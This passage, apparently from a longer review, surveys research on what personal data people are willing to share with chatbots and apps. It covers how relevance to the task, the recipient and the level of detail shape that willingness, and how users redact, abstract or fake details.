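People who were reluctant to share information in a chat were not always more careful when signing up. Women were less willing than men to share several kinds of data, including photos and banking details, but their odds of having signed up under a false name or with an anonymous address were about a tenth of men's. This estimate is rough because so few people had done either.

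People may make this exception because they see an email address as a key to the account and not as part of what they tell the chatbot. Contextual integrity would treat these as separate flows, with the address going to the company on the understanding that it will be used for logging in. But the linking formula still applies. If the address contains the user's name, or is the one she uses everywhere else, the company can connect it to everything she types afterwards, and keeping her name out of the chat protects her much less than she may think. Five of Malki and colleagues' participants saw this problem and asked for a way to use the full app without tying their data to an email address.

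*Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between email and phone. It surveyed 330 Saudi nationals between June and August 2025 about sharing personal data with AI tools. Students, employees and unemployed people all shared their personal email address most often and their phone number least often. Employees were the most cautious. Their average probability of sharing a date of birth was about 0.18, half that of unemployed respondents.

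The survey's ranking is more reliable than its rates. The researchers describe the survey as nationwide, but they recruited volunteers through an open link, and nearly half of the respondents lived in the central region. They also asked whether respondents "or their peers" had shared data, so an answer may describe a friend. Some people may have counted the email address they used to sign up, which would help explain why email came first. Still, the order of email and phone matches the one Cranor and colleagues found 27 years earlier in a different country, with a different technology.

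People hide their names when confiding, as the companion users did, but supply them when the result needs to include them. Malki and colleagues cite earlier research in which users gave their names and employment histories for help with a CV, and a cover letter requires the same information. A user could type a placeholder and fill in the name later, but someone who pastes in an existing CV to improve it will probably also share a phone number and home address without deciding to.

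Companion users were more sharply divided over photos. At least four refused to share them, but two were comfortable doing so. One of those two also used a fake name and avoided identifying usernames. A face can be easier to trace than a common name, so hiding a name while sharing photos makes little sense as protection against the company. The user may have wanted the companion to know what they looked like.

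People seem to have become less willing to share their home addresses. In 1998, 44% of web users were comfortable giving one, four times as many as for a phone number, but in the 2026 US survey of chatbot users, almost as many people hesitated over a postal address as over a phone number. The two surveys asked different questions, and the change could be due to the move from websites to chatbots as easily as to the passage of time. Websites that sell goods need an address to deliver them, which chatbots didn't do until recently.

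Phone numbers have stayed near the bottom of every list of what people will share that separates them from other contact details. "Off-limits" is therefore a fair description of how most people treat them in a chat, though this strong habit is not absolute. Even in 1998, 11% of 381 survey respondents were comfortable giving their phone number to a website. Only card and social security numbers met more resistance, and no respondent said they were always comfortable giving either.

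## How an app's function changes what users will share

People usually decide whether to share an item of data while they are trying to get something from an app, such as a meal plan or an explanation of a blood test, and what they want affects what they share. Someone using a diet app enters her weight because the meal plan depends on it, though she might not tell a colleague.

She can judge the app's request by whether the number will improve the plan, whether it is appropriate for a diet app to ask for it, and who else will see it. In the privacy calculus, an item that improves the plan raises *B*, the expected benefit. A request that doesn't fit the app's purpose raises *p*, the probability of harm, because it suggests that the company wants the data for something else. Another recipient can raise both *p* and *H*, the size of the harm. An insurer, for instance, could charge her more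 because of her weight.

The benefit is the easiest of these to judge, because she can read the plan and decide whether it is any good. She mostly has to guess what the company later does with the data about her weight.

### What early ChatGPT users put first

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 chatbot users in 2023, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT, then in its first year. Participants went through their past chatbot conversations with the researchers and explained what they had shared and why. When they chose a chatbot or decided what to tell it, they generally thought about whether it could do the job and how much trouble it would be. They raised privacy worries when they talked about particular uses.

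They had shared data that closely matched the task. They gave zip codes for advice on where to move, age, height and weight for diet and exercise plans, and work histories for help with a CV. One man entered detailed medical results only after ChatGPT had confirmed that it could explain them at length. Others withheld data when they doubted that the chatbot could do the job. So users see an item as relevant only if they think the app can use it. If so, people will probably tell better chatbots more about themselves, even if their attitudes to privacy stay the same.

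Six participants treated ChatGPT somewhat like a friend or therapist. One told it about his dead brother, and its replies kept prompting him for more memories. Such a conversation has no task that would make some details irrelevant, which may be one reason people confide so much in companion apps.

Convenience could lead people to share more or less. One woman uploaded documents containing original research data to Claude because it made uploading easy. Another pasted only parts of her CV into ChatGPT because she couldn't be bothered to select the whole thing. This protected her about as well as caution would have, but it would protect her less today because chatbots now routinely accept whole files.

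Participants sometimes withheld data they thought would identify them uniquely. One never gave ChatGPT her phone number or address, in case human reviewers at the company used them to track her. Another withheld her birth date because it can help someone reset a password. A third was happy to name her city, which she compared to saying "I live on the earth".

Even when people understood that a detail would help the chatbot, they differed in how willing they were to share it. Two women asked for diet and exercise advice, for which weight is useful. One gave hers without concern, and the other entered a false figure, so any plan she got was based on the wrong weight. A man who wanted financial advice thought it would help to describe his household's income and children, but never felt comfortable doing so. He gave only general information, got less helpful answers and ended the conversation.

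Nineteen interviews can show that people reason in these ways, but not how many do. The sample probably leaves out some of the people who share most, since volunteers knew they would have to discuss their chats. One person who qualified for an interview withdrew over privacy concerns. People also have to notice a piece of information before they can judge it, and some participants in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) said they hadn't thought about the personal data they gave chatbots until they used a privacy panel.

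### When a survey tells people the data is relevant

If relevance to the task matters, people should refuse less often when told to assume the data is relevant. The chatbot surveys described so far did not test this directly, but two of them can be compared. Malki and colleagues told their UK participants to assume relevance, while Gumusel and colleagues mentioned no task to their US participants. For health data, 20.9% refused in the UK survey and 70.0% hesitated in the US one. The figures for contact details were much closer, with 65.9% refusing in the UK, and 82.8% hesitating over a phone number and 80.5% over a postal address in the US.

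The gap between the US and UK surveys is 49 percentage points for health and about 15 to 17 for contact details. Part of this difference arises because a figure that is already high has less room to rise. Comparing odds allows for this limit. The odds of hesitating over medical information in the US survey were about nine times the odds of refusing to share health data in the UK survey, but for phone numbers the ratio was only about 2.5.

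The privacy calculus would predict this pattern. Telling people that an item is relevant raises *B* but does not change the expected harm, *p* × *H*, so it changes the decision only when the expected harm is smaller than the new benefit. Suppose a relevant item is worth 10 of the invented units used earlier. A user would then share a health fact with an expected harm of 6, which she would have withheld if it had no use. Her phone number also has an expected harm of 6 on its own. But if she has told the app about her depression, and the number identifies her as surely as her name would, sharing it also links her to the conversation, which adds 9.5. The total expected harm is then 15.5, so she would withhold the number even when it is relevant.

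The size of these gaps depends on where one draws the line between refusing and hesitating. If everyone in the UK survey who was less than "moderately" willing counts as hesitant, the UK figures become 52.6% for health and 88.2% for contact details. The health gap then shrinks to 17 points, and the British participants look slightly more guarded about contact details than the Americans. Either way, the health gap is still more than 20 points larger than the gap for phone numbers.

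The results for financial data are harder to explain. A budget helps a chatbot plan someone's spending just as a diagnosis helps it explain a drug, so the instruction should have made people more willing to share both. Yet 28.4% of the UK participants refused to share their budget and purchases, and nearly the same share of the US participants, 28.8%, hesitated to share their income. By the looser count, the UK participants were far more reluctant than the US participants. Either relevance affects people's willingness to share health data much more than financial data, or something else caused the health gap.

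The two surveys also differed in country, sampling and wording. Any of these differences could widen the gap for health without affecting phone numbers, so the comparison is consistent with an effect of relevance but does not prove one.

In the pilot by Malki and colleagues, many people struggled to answer without a task in mind. This is more direct evidence that people think about relevance, although the pilot produced no percentages. The US participants managed without a task, perhaps because they only had to pick the items they were most hesitant about. Without imagining a conversation, people can tell that they would mind sharing a card number more than their age, but it is hard for them to say how willing they would be to share either.

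Gumusel and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Belen-Saglam and colleagues that people's sensitivity about some kinds of data differed when the context made that data irrelevant, particularly in healthcare and finance. A cleaner test would be to tell a random half of one sample to assume the data is relevant, then ask everyone the same questions. If the account here is right, the instruction would greatly reduce refusals to share health and budget data, but reduce refusals to share phone numbers much less.

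### Whether the request fits the app

*Exposures Exposed* (Bakopoulou, Shuba and Markopoulou, 2020) studied how well people can match data to an app's purpose, before chatbots were widespread. The researchers recorded the network traffic of 400 popular Android apps to see what personal data each one sent and where it went. They then showed the results to about 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each combination of data type and app category, participants said whether the app needed the data and, if not, whether sharing it might be harmful. They could also answer that they didn't know or care.

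Participants accepted that weather and travel apps would send a user's location. They were most suspicious of games and of music, lifestyle, personalisation and tool apps, which they thought should work without personal data. One of the real cases, the puzzle game Flow Free, sent the user's city to an advertising server while running in the background.

People can tell that a game doesn't need their location, but they are poor judges of requests for data they don't understand, such as a phone's serial number. Phones carry several identification numbers that advertisers can use to follow someone from app to app. The researchers thought almost no app should collect these numbers, yet participants rated them as unnecessary but harmless in about a third of the combinations that involved them.

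The ratings are also less precise than they look. The researchers scored the answers from 1 ("I don't know or care") to 4 ("not needed" and maybe harmful) and averaged them. If half the participants thought an app needed an item (2) and the other half thought it unnecessary and possibly harmful (4), the average would be 3, the score for "not needed" but harmless, which none of them had chosen.

It is harder to judge what data a general-purpose chatbot needs than what a weather app needs. Malki and colleagues point out that it is difficult to anticipate what data an app like ChatGPT will collect, because it can talk about almost anything. Users can't rule out any kind of data from the app's category, so they have to work out what the chatbot needs in each conversation.

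Users have more information for deciding what to share when an AI app has a single purpose. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) studied MiWaves, an app that helps people aged 18 to 25 cut down on cannabis. Twice a day it asks about their cannabis use, sleep and mood, among other things, and an algorithm learns when to send them encouragement. After the trial, 112 participants rated how comfortable they would be with an app collecting six kinds of data automatically, from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("very comfortable").

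| Data collected automatically | Average comfort (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Physical activity, such as steps and heart rate | 6.70 |
| Sleep | 6.33 |
| Speed of movement | 4.70 |
| Location | 3.46 |
| Text messages | 2.81 |
| Social media messages | 2.49 |

Sleep and exercise, the two things on this list that MiWaves already asked about, scored highest. Of the 112, 102 also agreed they felt comfortable answering the app's personal questions, which were mostly about drug use and state of mind. Both results fit the idea that people accept data collection when they can see what it is for.

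But messages are also more sensitive than step counts in any app, and they contain other people's words as well as the user's. The question was about "an app" in general, so participants may not have had MiWaves in mind. To separate relevance from sensitivity, the researchers would have had to ask about the same six kinds of data for an app with a different purpose. The paper's standard deviations are also too small to be right. For one yes-or-no question, coded 1 and 2, the average is 1.28, so the standard deviation must be about 0.45, but the paper gives 0.07. The averages may well be correct, but the reported standard deviations can't be used to judge how much participants disagreed.

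People can also rely on someone they trust to judge whether the data an app collects fits its function. For *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 users of health apps, aged 20 to 36. Several said they would share health data more readily with an app that a doctor had recommended. One thought they wouldn't question what an app collected if their therapist had told them to use it and their health had improved. Relying on a clinician is a sensible way to judge whether the data is useful, but a therapist probably knows little about where the app's developer sends it.

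Several of these participants didn't mind if an app could not explain how it had reached a recommendation. But they wanted to know which of their data it had used, so they could tell whether each item had been worth sharing. For a meal plan, an app could easily list the facts it had used, which would make it obvious if it had asked for more than it needed.

### Who else receives it

The same piece of personal data can be acceptable to share with one recipient and not with another, even when it is equally useful to both. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 older adults used an AI voice assistant named ARC for three days. It talked them through sessions on topics such as memory strategies, exercise and their life stories. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they were with the use of seven kinds of personal data.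 They gave separate ratings for ARC, which would use the data to personalise its support, and for clinicians and "care partners" (such as relatives who help to look after them), to whom ARC might pass it on.

Participants' comfort averaged 5.50 with ARC as the recipient, 5.28 with clinicians and 5.05 with care partners. They were most comfortable with the use of their demographic data (5.89) and much less comfortable with the use of their reminiscences (4.59) and voice recordings (4.90). How much the recipient mattered also depended on the kind of data.

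In the phone survey by Leom and colleagues, by contrast, people strongly preferred telling their family about their health to telling a commercial organisation. ARC may have done better because participants had just used it and could see what it did with their data. They may also have imagined relatives reading things they would sooner tell a machine, but the researchers didn't ask for reasons. The researchers warn against reading the ratings as greater trust in AI. Participants rated sharing with people on the second day and ARC's own use of their data on the third, so the extra day with the assistant may explain some of the difference. All the data flows were also hypothetical, and no life stories were sent to family or doctors.

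Some worries about who receives data apply only to particular people. One of the students interviewed by Zhang and colleagues hoped her professors would never find out that she wrote her emails to them with AI. Another participant had seen targeted advertising after conversations with Bing's chatbot but not with ChatGPT, and preferred ChatGPT for that reason. Three of the health-app users interviewed by Ryan and colleagues mentioned apps that track menstruation, and one feared that a government could use the data against women seeking abortions. Such an app needs the dates of someone's periods to work, so the data's relevance to the task does not reduce that fear.

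Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, found that people closely linked the purpose of sharing data with who would receive it. In 2024 they held focus groups with 41 UK adults about giving health records to AI research, and described three scenarios. Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer study that wanted limited data for a defined purpose. They were more ambivalent about a general research database, in a scenario where it was introduced during a mental health appointment. They were most cautious about a study that involved a child's data, transfers abroad and a commercial company.

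Because the scenarios differed in several ways at once, they cannot show how much each change mattered, but participants did explain their reasoning. One said that, if asked for large amounts of data, they would want to know "is it actually necessary?" Participants generally distrusted companies' motives but accepted that companies could profit if patients benefited and there were strict safeguards.

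Some also saw a problem with requiring that data be necessary, because AI systems may improve with more varied data and researchers may discover only afterwards which details were useful. Similarly, if a chatbot remembers its users, a remark about a bad back that is irrelevant to a question about train times might improve an answer about office chairs six months later. Users who share only what the current task needs will miss some of these benefits, but those who share everything in case it helps are no longer judging what is relevant.

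### What weighs most

Two large experiments tried to measure how much these considerations matter relative to each other, and reached quite different conclusions. Grande, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses*, used a *conjoint experiment*, a technique from market research. Researchers show people offers that vary in several features at once and work out from their ratings how much each feature counts, rather than asking them directly which features they care about.

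In July 2020, 3,543 US adults rated scenarios in which an organisation used their digital information for a purpose connected with health. The scenarios varied in four ways:

- the type of information, with nine versions, including bank and card spending, internet searches, step counts and health records
- the user, which was a university hospital, a drug company or a digital technology company
- the use, which was research, improving health care or marketing
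- the disease involved, which was cancer, diabetes, depression or COVID-19

Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen combinations out of a possible 324 (9 × 3 × 3 × 4), on a five-point scale from "definitely would not share" to "definitely would share".

The researchers estimated how far each version of a feature raised or lowered the average rating. For each feature, they took the range, which is the distance between its most and least popular versions, and calculated

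weight of a feature = its range ÷ the sum of all four ranges

Compared with health records, step counts raised the rating by 0.22 and bank and card spending lowered it by 0.56, so the range for type of information was 0.78. The range was 0.23 for the user, 0.16 for the use and about 0.14 for the disease. Type of information therefore accounted for 59.1% of the weight, the user for 17.3%, the use for 12.3% and the disease for 11.3%.

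These weights depend on which versions the researchers included. Without bank and card spending, which people disliked far more than anything else on the list, the range for type of information would have fallen to 0.50 and its weight to just under half. Including a use more alarming than marketing would have raised the weight of use. The ranking of the four features is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

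The scenario experiment by Tran and colleagues had a very different result. The only factors with a detectable effect were the terms on which outsiders received people's ChatGPT conversations (consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details). The purpose, which ranged from studying the risks of AI to personalising advertisements, made no detectable difference, and neither did the topic of the conversations.

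Although the terms mattered most in one experiment, they moved people less than the type of information did in the other. With consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details all in place, the average rating in the researchers' reference scenario was about 41 out of 100, still on the disapproving side of neutral. Taking all three away lowers it to about 34. In the conjoint experiment, the gap between step counts and bank spending was 0.78 on a scale four points long, equivalent to about 20 points out of 100.

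Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what each team chose to vary. Grande and colleagues did not vary consent or anonymity, so their study could not show how much either matters. Tran and colleagues asked only about ChatGPT conversations, so the type of information could vary only by topic. Someone who considers the whole chat log private may see little difference between its health and work sections.

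The two experiments do conflict on how the recipient affects willingness to share. In the conjoint experiment, people were less willing to share with a technology company than with a university hospital, by the equivalent of about 6 points out of 100. In the ChatGPT experiment, a big technology company scored about 1 point higher than a hospital, with a margin of error of about 2 points, so a 6-point penalty is very unlikely. The questions were different, and the conjoint experiment took place during the first summer of COVID-19, when hospitals may have been unusually popular.

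The ChatGPT experiment combined recipients and purposes at random, which may also have hidden an effect. For example, a scenario could have a hospital that wanted someone's chats to fight terrorism. Contextual integrity would predict that people judge a recipient together with its purpose, so they might respond more favorably to a hospital assessing mental health than to one fighting terrorism. The analysis averaged over these cases. The researchers tested whether people's general privacy attitudes changed the effects of consent and location, but they don't report testing whether the effect of the recipient depended on the purpose.

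Both experiments concerned organisations that would use people's data for something other than a task those people wanted done. The 12.3% weight for use reflects how much people care whether a third party does research or marketing. People could care much more about use when they tell a meal-planning app about a nut allergy, because they have to eat the meals.

Differences between people were larger than the effect of any change to the scenario. Grande and colleagues used a statistical method to divide participants into three groups, each made up of people with similar answers. For a cancer study by a university hospital using health records, the groups' average ratings were about 2.0, 3.3 and 4.3. The gap between the lowest and highest was nearly three times the effect of changing the type of information. The researchers had already set aside another 337 people, 9.5% of the total, who answered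 "definitely would not share" to all 15 scenarios.

### A better answer or a payment

When the diet app's user mentions her nut allergy, she gets a plan that she can safely eat. If the app offers her 10% off for her phone number, the discount has nothing to do with what the number is for. The privacy calculus counts both the plan and the discount as benefits (*B*), but they affect her decision differently because only the plan makes it clear why the app asks for the information. The discount may even put her off, as the offer of money for irrelevant data did in the study of online purchases described earlier.

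The two benefits also differ in whether users need to give true information to get them. A user may get the same discount with a made-up phone number, but reporting a made-up allergy produces the wrong plan.

Tran and colleagues came close to comparing a functional benefit with a payment in their two offers, more personal answers and the $200 subscription. The subscription did slightly better at getting access to email, though one would expect the opposite if a functional benefit counted for more than a payment. But the functional offer was vague. People couldn't tell from "more personalized responses and insights" what a chatbot would do with their inbox, whereas a subscription has a price. Access to an inbox is also a much bigger request than a single fact, because it covers every message, including those unrelated to any task.

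The subscription also made people's answers more varied. The standard deviation for email rose from 23.8 to 32.1. If everyone had become more willing by the same amount, the standard deviation would not have changed. The offer probably made some people much more willing to share and others no more willing, though answers bunched near zero tend to spread out whenever the average rises.

The clearest evidence that function matters comes from the same survey's questions about chat history, because the data stayed the same while its use changed. Average willingness, out of 100, was:

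- 62.9 for more personal chatbot answers
- 47.7 for better search results
- 46.9 for better product recommendations
- 32.6 for moderating the user's social media feed
- 26.6 for making the user's social media posts more popular

Willingness to share falls 36 points as the use moves further from the chatbot. A new use usually also involves a new recipient, so the questions cannot separate the effects of the two. Payment hardly mattered, since people were almost equally willing to share the same data for the subscription as for more personal answers.

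In the scenario experiment, the same people's ratings did not depend on purpose, which seems to contradict these answers. But the scenarios always sent the chats to an outside organisation, and most of the purposes served somebody other than the user. In the questions about chat history, participants were deciding whether to use their own data for their own benefit, as they do when they tell a diet app their weight.

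## Sharing less detail in place of refusing

A woman who won't give the diet app her date of birth can still tell it that she is in her forties. A rough age is enough to get nearly the same meal plan, and the company learns less about her. She has lowered the *detail level*, which is how exact a shared item is. She could instead keep the detail and remove whatever shows that it is about her.

### Redaction, abstraction and faking

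When Malki and colleagues asked open questions about protecting privacy, 67 participants suggested steps users can take themselves, mostly sharing less. Some did not use chatbots for sensitive matters at all, and others edited their prompts. *Redaction* replaces a specific item, such as a name or an email address, with a placeholder. *Abstraction* rewrites a passage in more general terms. Users can also *fake* an item by giving a false value, as one woman interviewed by Zhang and colleagues did with her weight.

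The table shows a warehouse worker's request for advice about a new diagnosis, first as she would naturally type it, then after each kind of edit. The details are invented.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | I live at 14 Alder Road, Leeds, and work nights in the warehouse at Brightwell Foods. I've just found out I have epilepsy. Should I tell my manager, and can I ask for day shifts? |
| Redacted | I live at ADDRESS and work nights in the warehouse at EMPLOYER. I've just found out I have CONDITION. Should I tell my manager, and can I ask for day shifts? |
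| Abstracted | I live in England and work nights in a warehouse. I've just found out I have a condition that can make me pass out. Should I tell my manager, and can I ask for day shifts? |
| Faked | I live at 3 Elm Close, Bristol, and work nights in the warehouse at Harlow Textiles. I've just found out I have asthma. Should I tell my manager, and can I ask for day shifts? |

Hiding the employer's name does her almost no harm, because the advice would be much the same for any warehouse. Hiding the whole address is a small mistake, because the chatbot needs to know which country's employment law applies. Hiding the diagnosis removes the fact her question depends on. The abstracted version is better because it mentions the danger of passing out near machinery, but it leaves out that lost sleep can trigger seizures, which is her best argument for day shifts. The false address and employer do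 no harm, but the false diagnosis could lead the chatbot to give her confident advice about dust. Unlike a false value, a placeholder shows that something is missing, so the chatbot can ask about it.

Her best prompt would combine these methods by giving only the country from her address, leaving out her employer and stating her real diagnosis. Her full address and employer identify her and add little to the answer, but the answer depends on her diagnosis.

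The privacy calculus can compare the versions if it includes the chance, *r*, that someone who sees the chat can tell whose it is. The net benefit of a version is then

*B* − *p* × *r* × *H*

Suppose a full answer is worth 9 to the woman who told an app about her depression, with the same invented figures as before: a 2% chance of a leak, a harm of 500, and an *r* of 0.05 without identifiers. If her prompt includes her address, *r* is 1 and the expected harm is 10, so she is better off not asking. If she leaves out her address and employer, the expected harm falls to 0.5 and the net benefit of asking is 8.5. If she also describes her diagnosis more vaguely, the harm of a leak might fall to 200 and the value of the answer to 6, for a net benefit of 5.8. The vaguer description lowers the value of the answer by 3 but the expected harm by only 0.3.

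That changes if other things she has typed identify her. With *r* at 0.6, the net benefit is 3 for sharing the exact diagnosis and 3.6 for sharing a less specific one. Abstraction is therefore most useful to people who can't be sure that removing identifiers has made them anonymous.

### How much detail people are comfortable with

Zufferey and colleagues wrote several versions of five kinds of data, from exact to vague, and asked people how comfortable they would be if they had to share each version with an online chatbot. The table shows the proportion of the 138 service-only users who answered "not at all comfortable" for the three most exact versions.

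| Kind of data | Most exact | Less exact | Less exact still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | exact address: 86% | town: 32% | county or region: 11% |
| Age | date of birth: 42% | year of birth: 18% | decade of birth: 7% |
| Hobbies | detailed schedule: 41% | activities and days: 23% | favourite activities: 9% |
| Politics | list of votes: 36% | preferred parties: 22% | place on the political spectrum: 13% |
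| Food | detailed meal schedule: 23% | how often they have things: 14% | favourite food and drink: 7% |

Discomfort fell each time the answer became less specific. The largest drop, 54 points, came between the exact address and the town. An address points to one household, while a town usually contains thousands, so most of the discomfort disappears when the answer stops identifying anyone.

People were also uncomfortable sharing exact details about harmless subjects. About as many people objected to giving a detailed schedule of their hobbies as to giving their date of birth, yet 70% were very or extremely comfortable sharing their general tastes in activities. A stranger could use a schedule to work out where and when to find someone.

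Sharing less detail helped less with politics. Only 19.6% were very or extremely comfortable sharing a list of their votes, and 37.6% were comfortable to that degree sharing their place on the political spectrum. Earlier in the survey, about 65% of the same group said they would be at most slightly worried about a chatbot company having data on their political views. Zufferey and colleagues suggest that people struggle to picture a privacy risk until they see a concrete example. That may explain the difference, but the two questions used different scales, and someone could easily be both "moderately comfortable" sharing a fact and only "slightly worried" about it.

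The questions probably exaggerate the effect of detail. Participants rated the versions of each item together, which encourages them to rate the vaguer ones more favourably. They also had no task in mind, so sharing less detail had no drawback for them.

### Separating detail from identity

A town is both less exact than an address and less identifying, so these ratings can't show which difference mattered. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, varied the two separately. They showed 169 US adults about ten scenarios each, drawn from a pool of 60, in which someone shares private information in a way that breaks ordinary privacy norms. In one, a person messages a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who survived partner violence.

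The researchers used an AI model to write nine versions of each message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In the vaguest version of one message, the sender says only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most exact version names her as Emily and includes her morning jogs in the park, her first therapy session and the name of the organisation whose meeting she attended. Participants answered yes or no to whether they would feel comfortable with each version. Some answered as the sender, some as the recipient and some as the person the message was about.

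Participants accepted some versions and rejected others in 72% of the 1,650 sets of nine answers. They rejected all nine versions in 13% and accepted all nine in 15%. A single question about whether the information could be shared would therefore have missed what people wanted in most cases.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, released these answers as a dataset and gave the share of participants who accepted each version:

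| | Anonymous | Hints at who it is | Identifies the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.8% | 56.9% | 36.7% |
| Moderately detailed | 67.6% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| Very detailed | 55.9% | 44.4% | 29.2% |

Identifying the person lowered acceptance more than adding detail did. People found a very detailed anonymous message far more acceptable than a vague one that named its subject. Adding detail lowered acceptance by 18 points when the message was anonymous, but by only 8 when it named the person.

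The formula above predicts the opposite, that embarrassing details should matter most when everyone knows whose they are. One explanation is that details also identify people. A reader who knows the park and the support group may work out who the anonymous friend is. Another, which Guo and colleagues suggest, is that most participants had already rejected the messages that named someone, so few people were left for the extra detail to put off.

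The averages mostly describe messages about other people, which made up 40 of the 60 scenarios. In these, the estimated odds of accepting a message that identified its subject were about a tenth of the odds for an anonymous one, and going from general to very detailed roughly halved the odds. In the other 20 scenarios, senders shared their own information, which is closer to what people do with a chatbot. Identifying the sender and going from general to very detailed each lowered the odds by a little over 40%. The effect of identity appeared mainly when an AI agent sent the message on the sender's behalf, and was not detectable when people sent it themselves.

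This makes sense for a message to a friend, who can see who sent it. It may also apply in part to chatbots, since the company can usually connect a user to her chats through her email address.

In messages about others, people with a strong need for privacy objected mainly to versions that identified someone. Guo and colleagues estimated that they accepted 15% of these versions, compared with 25% for people with a weak need for privacy. The two groups accepted anonymous versions at nearly the same rate (about 72% and 71%).

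The researchers highlighted the details and identifiers in each message and told participants to base their judgments on them, which probably made both effects larger than they would be in ordinary life.

### Predicting the right level

It is hard for an app to choose the level of detail for its users because people draw the line in very different places. When two participants judged the same nine messages in the same role, they agreed on 59% of them on average, compared with about 50% by chance. Individuals also varied across situations, with about 36% of a participant's answers differing between any two of their scenarios.

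CIDER tested whether AI models could predict how much detail a given person would accept sharing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the 12 models, got 61.9% of answers right when it saw only the scenario, and 72.5% when it also saw the person's answers in six other scenarios. A fixed rule that accepts whichever versions most participants accepted would score about 62% on the same data, so the model did better than the rule only when it had the person's other answers.

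Newer models may do better, but an app that is wrong a quarter of the time would still often reveal more than its user wanted. The best models also create a privacy problem because they run on a company's servers, so they can learn someone's limits only if the company receives a record of their past choices. With the same six examples, models small enough to run on a user's own device scored between 58% and 63%, no better than the fixed rule.

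### Whether coarse data are good enough

The diet app can plan meals knowing only that the user is a woman in her forties, but some tasks need exact facts. In *Puda*, Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse an AI travel planner performs when it gets vaguer information. Their system records a user's web browsing and lets the user decide whether an app receives the history itself, keywords taken from it, or categories chosen from a fixed list.

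Eight people in Japan played 20 fictional characters, such as an 18-year-old interested in K-pop, and visited 50 to 110 web pages as each one. The planner then suggested trips for the characters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model behind the planner, also scored the plans from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the character's tastes, how novel they were and how well the planner justified them.

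| Data the planner received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Profile only (name, age, date of birth, gender, address) | 3.30 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 256 | 3.96 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| Profile and keywords (best version) | 4.27 |
| Profile and detailed browsing history | 4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues report that the planner's score with the finest categories was 97.2% of its score with the detailed history. That percentage understates the loss, because the planner scored 2.28 with no data. Adding the detailed history to the profile raised the score by 1.02 points, and adding the finest categories raised it by 0.90, or 88% as much. Adding the list of 26 categories raised it only 42% as much as the detailed history did.

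Plans based on the history had better justifications (4.69, versus 4.42 for the finest categories), presumably because the planner could point to pages the character had visited. But keywords produced slightly more novel suggestions than the history did.

The planner also processed less text and finished sooner with coarse data than with the detailed history. Even the finest categories took about as little text and time as the profile alone. But the experiment protected less privacy than this suggests, because it used a model on OpenAI's servers to turn the browsing history into categories. A user who wanted to keep her history from every company would need a model that could do this on her own device.

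The scores may favour plans based on the detailed history, because the judge could see it, and they matched those of human raters only moderately well (correlations of 0.45 to 0.53). More importantly, the experiment never made the identifying data vaguer. Every planner that received any data received the character's name, date of birth and home address, and only the amount of detail about people's interests, which most users share readily, varied. The profile alone supplied half of the total improvement, and a travel planner probably needs little more of it than an age band and a region, though the experiment did not test this.

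Some users report a larger drop in quality. In a survey by Malki and colleagues, six of the 151 people who gave usable answers to the open questions said that their edited prompts produced less relevant responses. One, who worked hard not to share personal information, wrote, "I feel the responses I get back are too generic". These people raised the problem unprompted, so the true number could be much higher. The survey also didn't compare their edited prompts with the originals.

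The difference between tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. A travel planner needs to know what someone likes, and "hot springs" conveys that as well as a list of the pages they read. Participants in the UK survey mentioned drafting emails, which need specific facts. A user can put in a placeholder for the recipient's name and fill it in afterwards, but if they describe a dispute with a landlord only in general terms, the email will be too vague.

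Users may also remove the wrong things. Malki and colleagues found that people mostly decided what to redact by intuition, and some weren't sure what was safe to leave in. Someone who removes every personal fact loses the information the task needs along with the information that identifies them. Two participants wanted a filter that would automatically flag or remove identifying details. This would help with names and phone numbers, but not with deciding whether a diagnosis was essential to the question.

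Users could find out which details matter by starting with a vague prompt and adding facts only if the answer is too general. The order matters because they can always add a detail later but may not be able to take one back. This takes extra effort, though, and some people will give up before they get a useful answer, as the man who asked ChatGPT for financial advice did.

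## Item-by-item weighing and blanket refusal

Deciding how much detail to give takes thought, and some people avoid it by refusing to share anything. They seem to be a small minority of chatbot users, probably fewer than one in ten. The best-known estimates of how many people put privacy first are much higher, but they come from questions about companies and the law, and the answers are poor predictors of what people will share.

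### Westin's three groups

Alan Westin, an American privacy scholar, ran more than thirty privacy surveys between 1978 and 2004 and divided consumers into three groups. *Privacy fundamentalists* think that companies should not be able to acquire people's data for their own purposes, and that people should refuse to provide it. *Privacy pragmatists* weigh the pros and cons of sharing, including how far they trust the company. The *privacy unconcerned* think the benefits of sharing far outweigh any abuse. Fundamentalists sound like blanket refusers, pragmatists like people who decide item by item, and the unconcerned like people who agree to everything.

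From 1995, Westin assigned people to these groups by asking how far they agreed with three statements:

- Consumers have lost all control over what companies do with their personal information.
- Most businesses handle that information properly.
- Existing laws and practices protect consumers' privacy reasonably well.

People who agree that consumers have lost control but disagree with the other two statements are fundamentalists. Those who give the opposite answer to all three are unconcerned, and everyone else is a pragmatist. Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014) put the statements to new samples in *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000* and compared the results with Westin's.

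| Survey | Fundamentalists | Pragmatists | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westin, 2001 | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Westin, 2003 | 26% | 64% | 10% |
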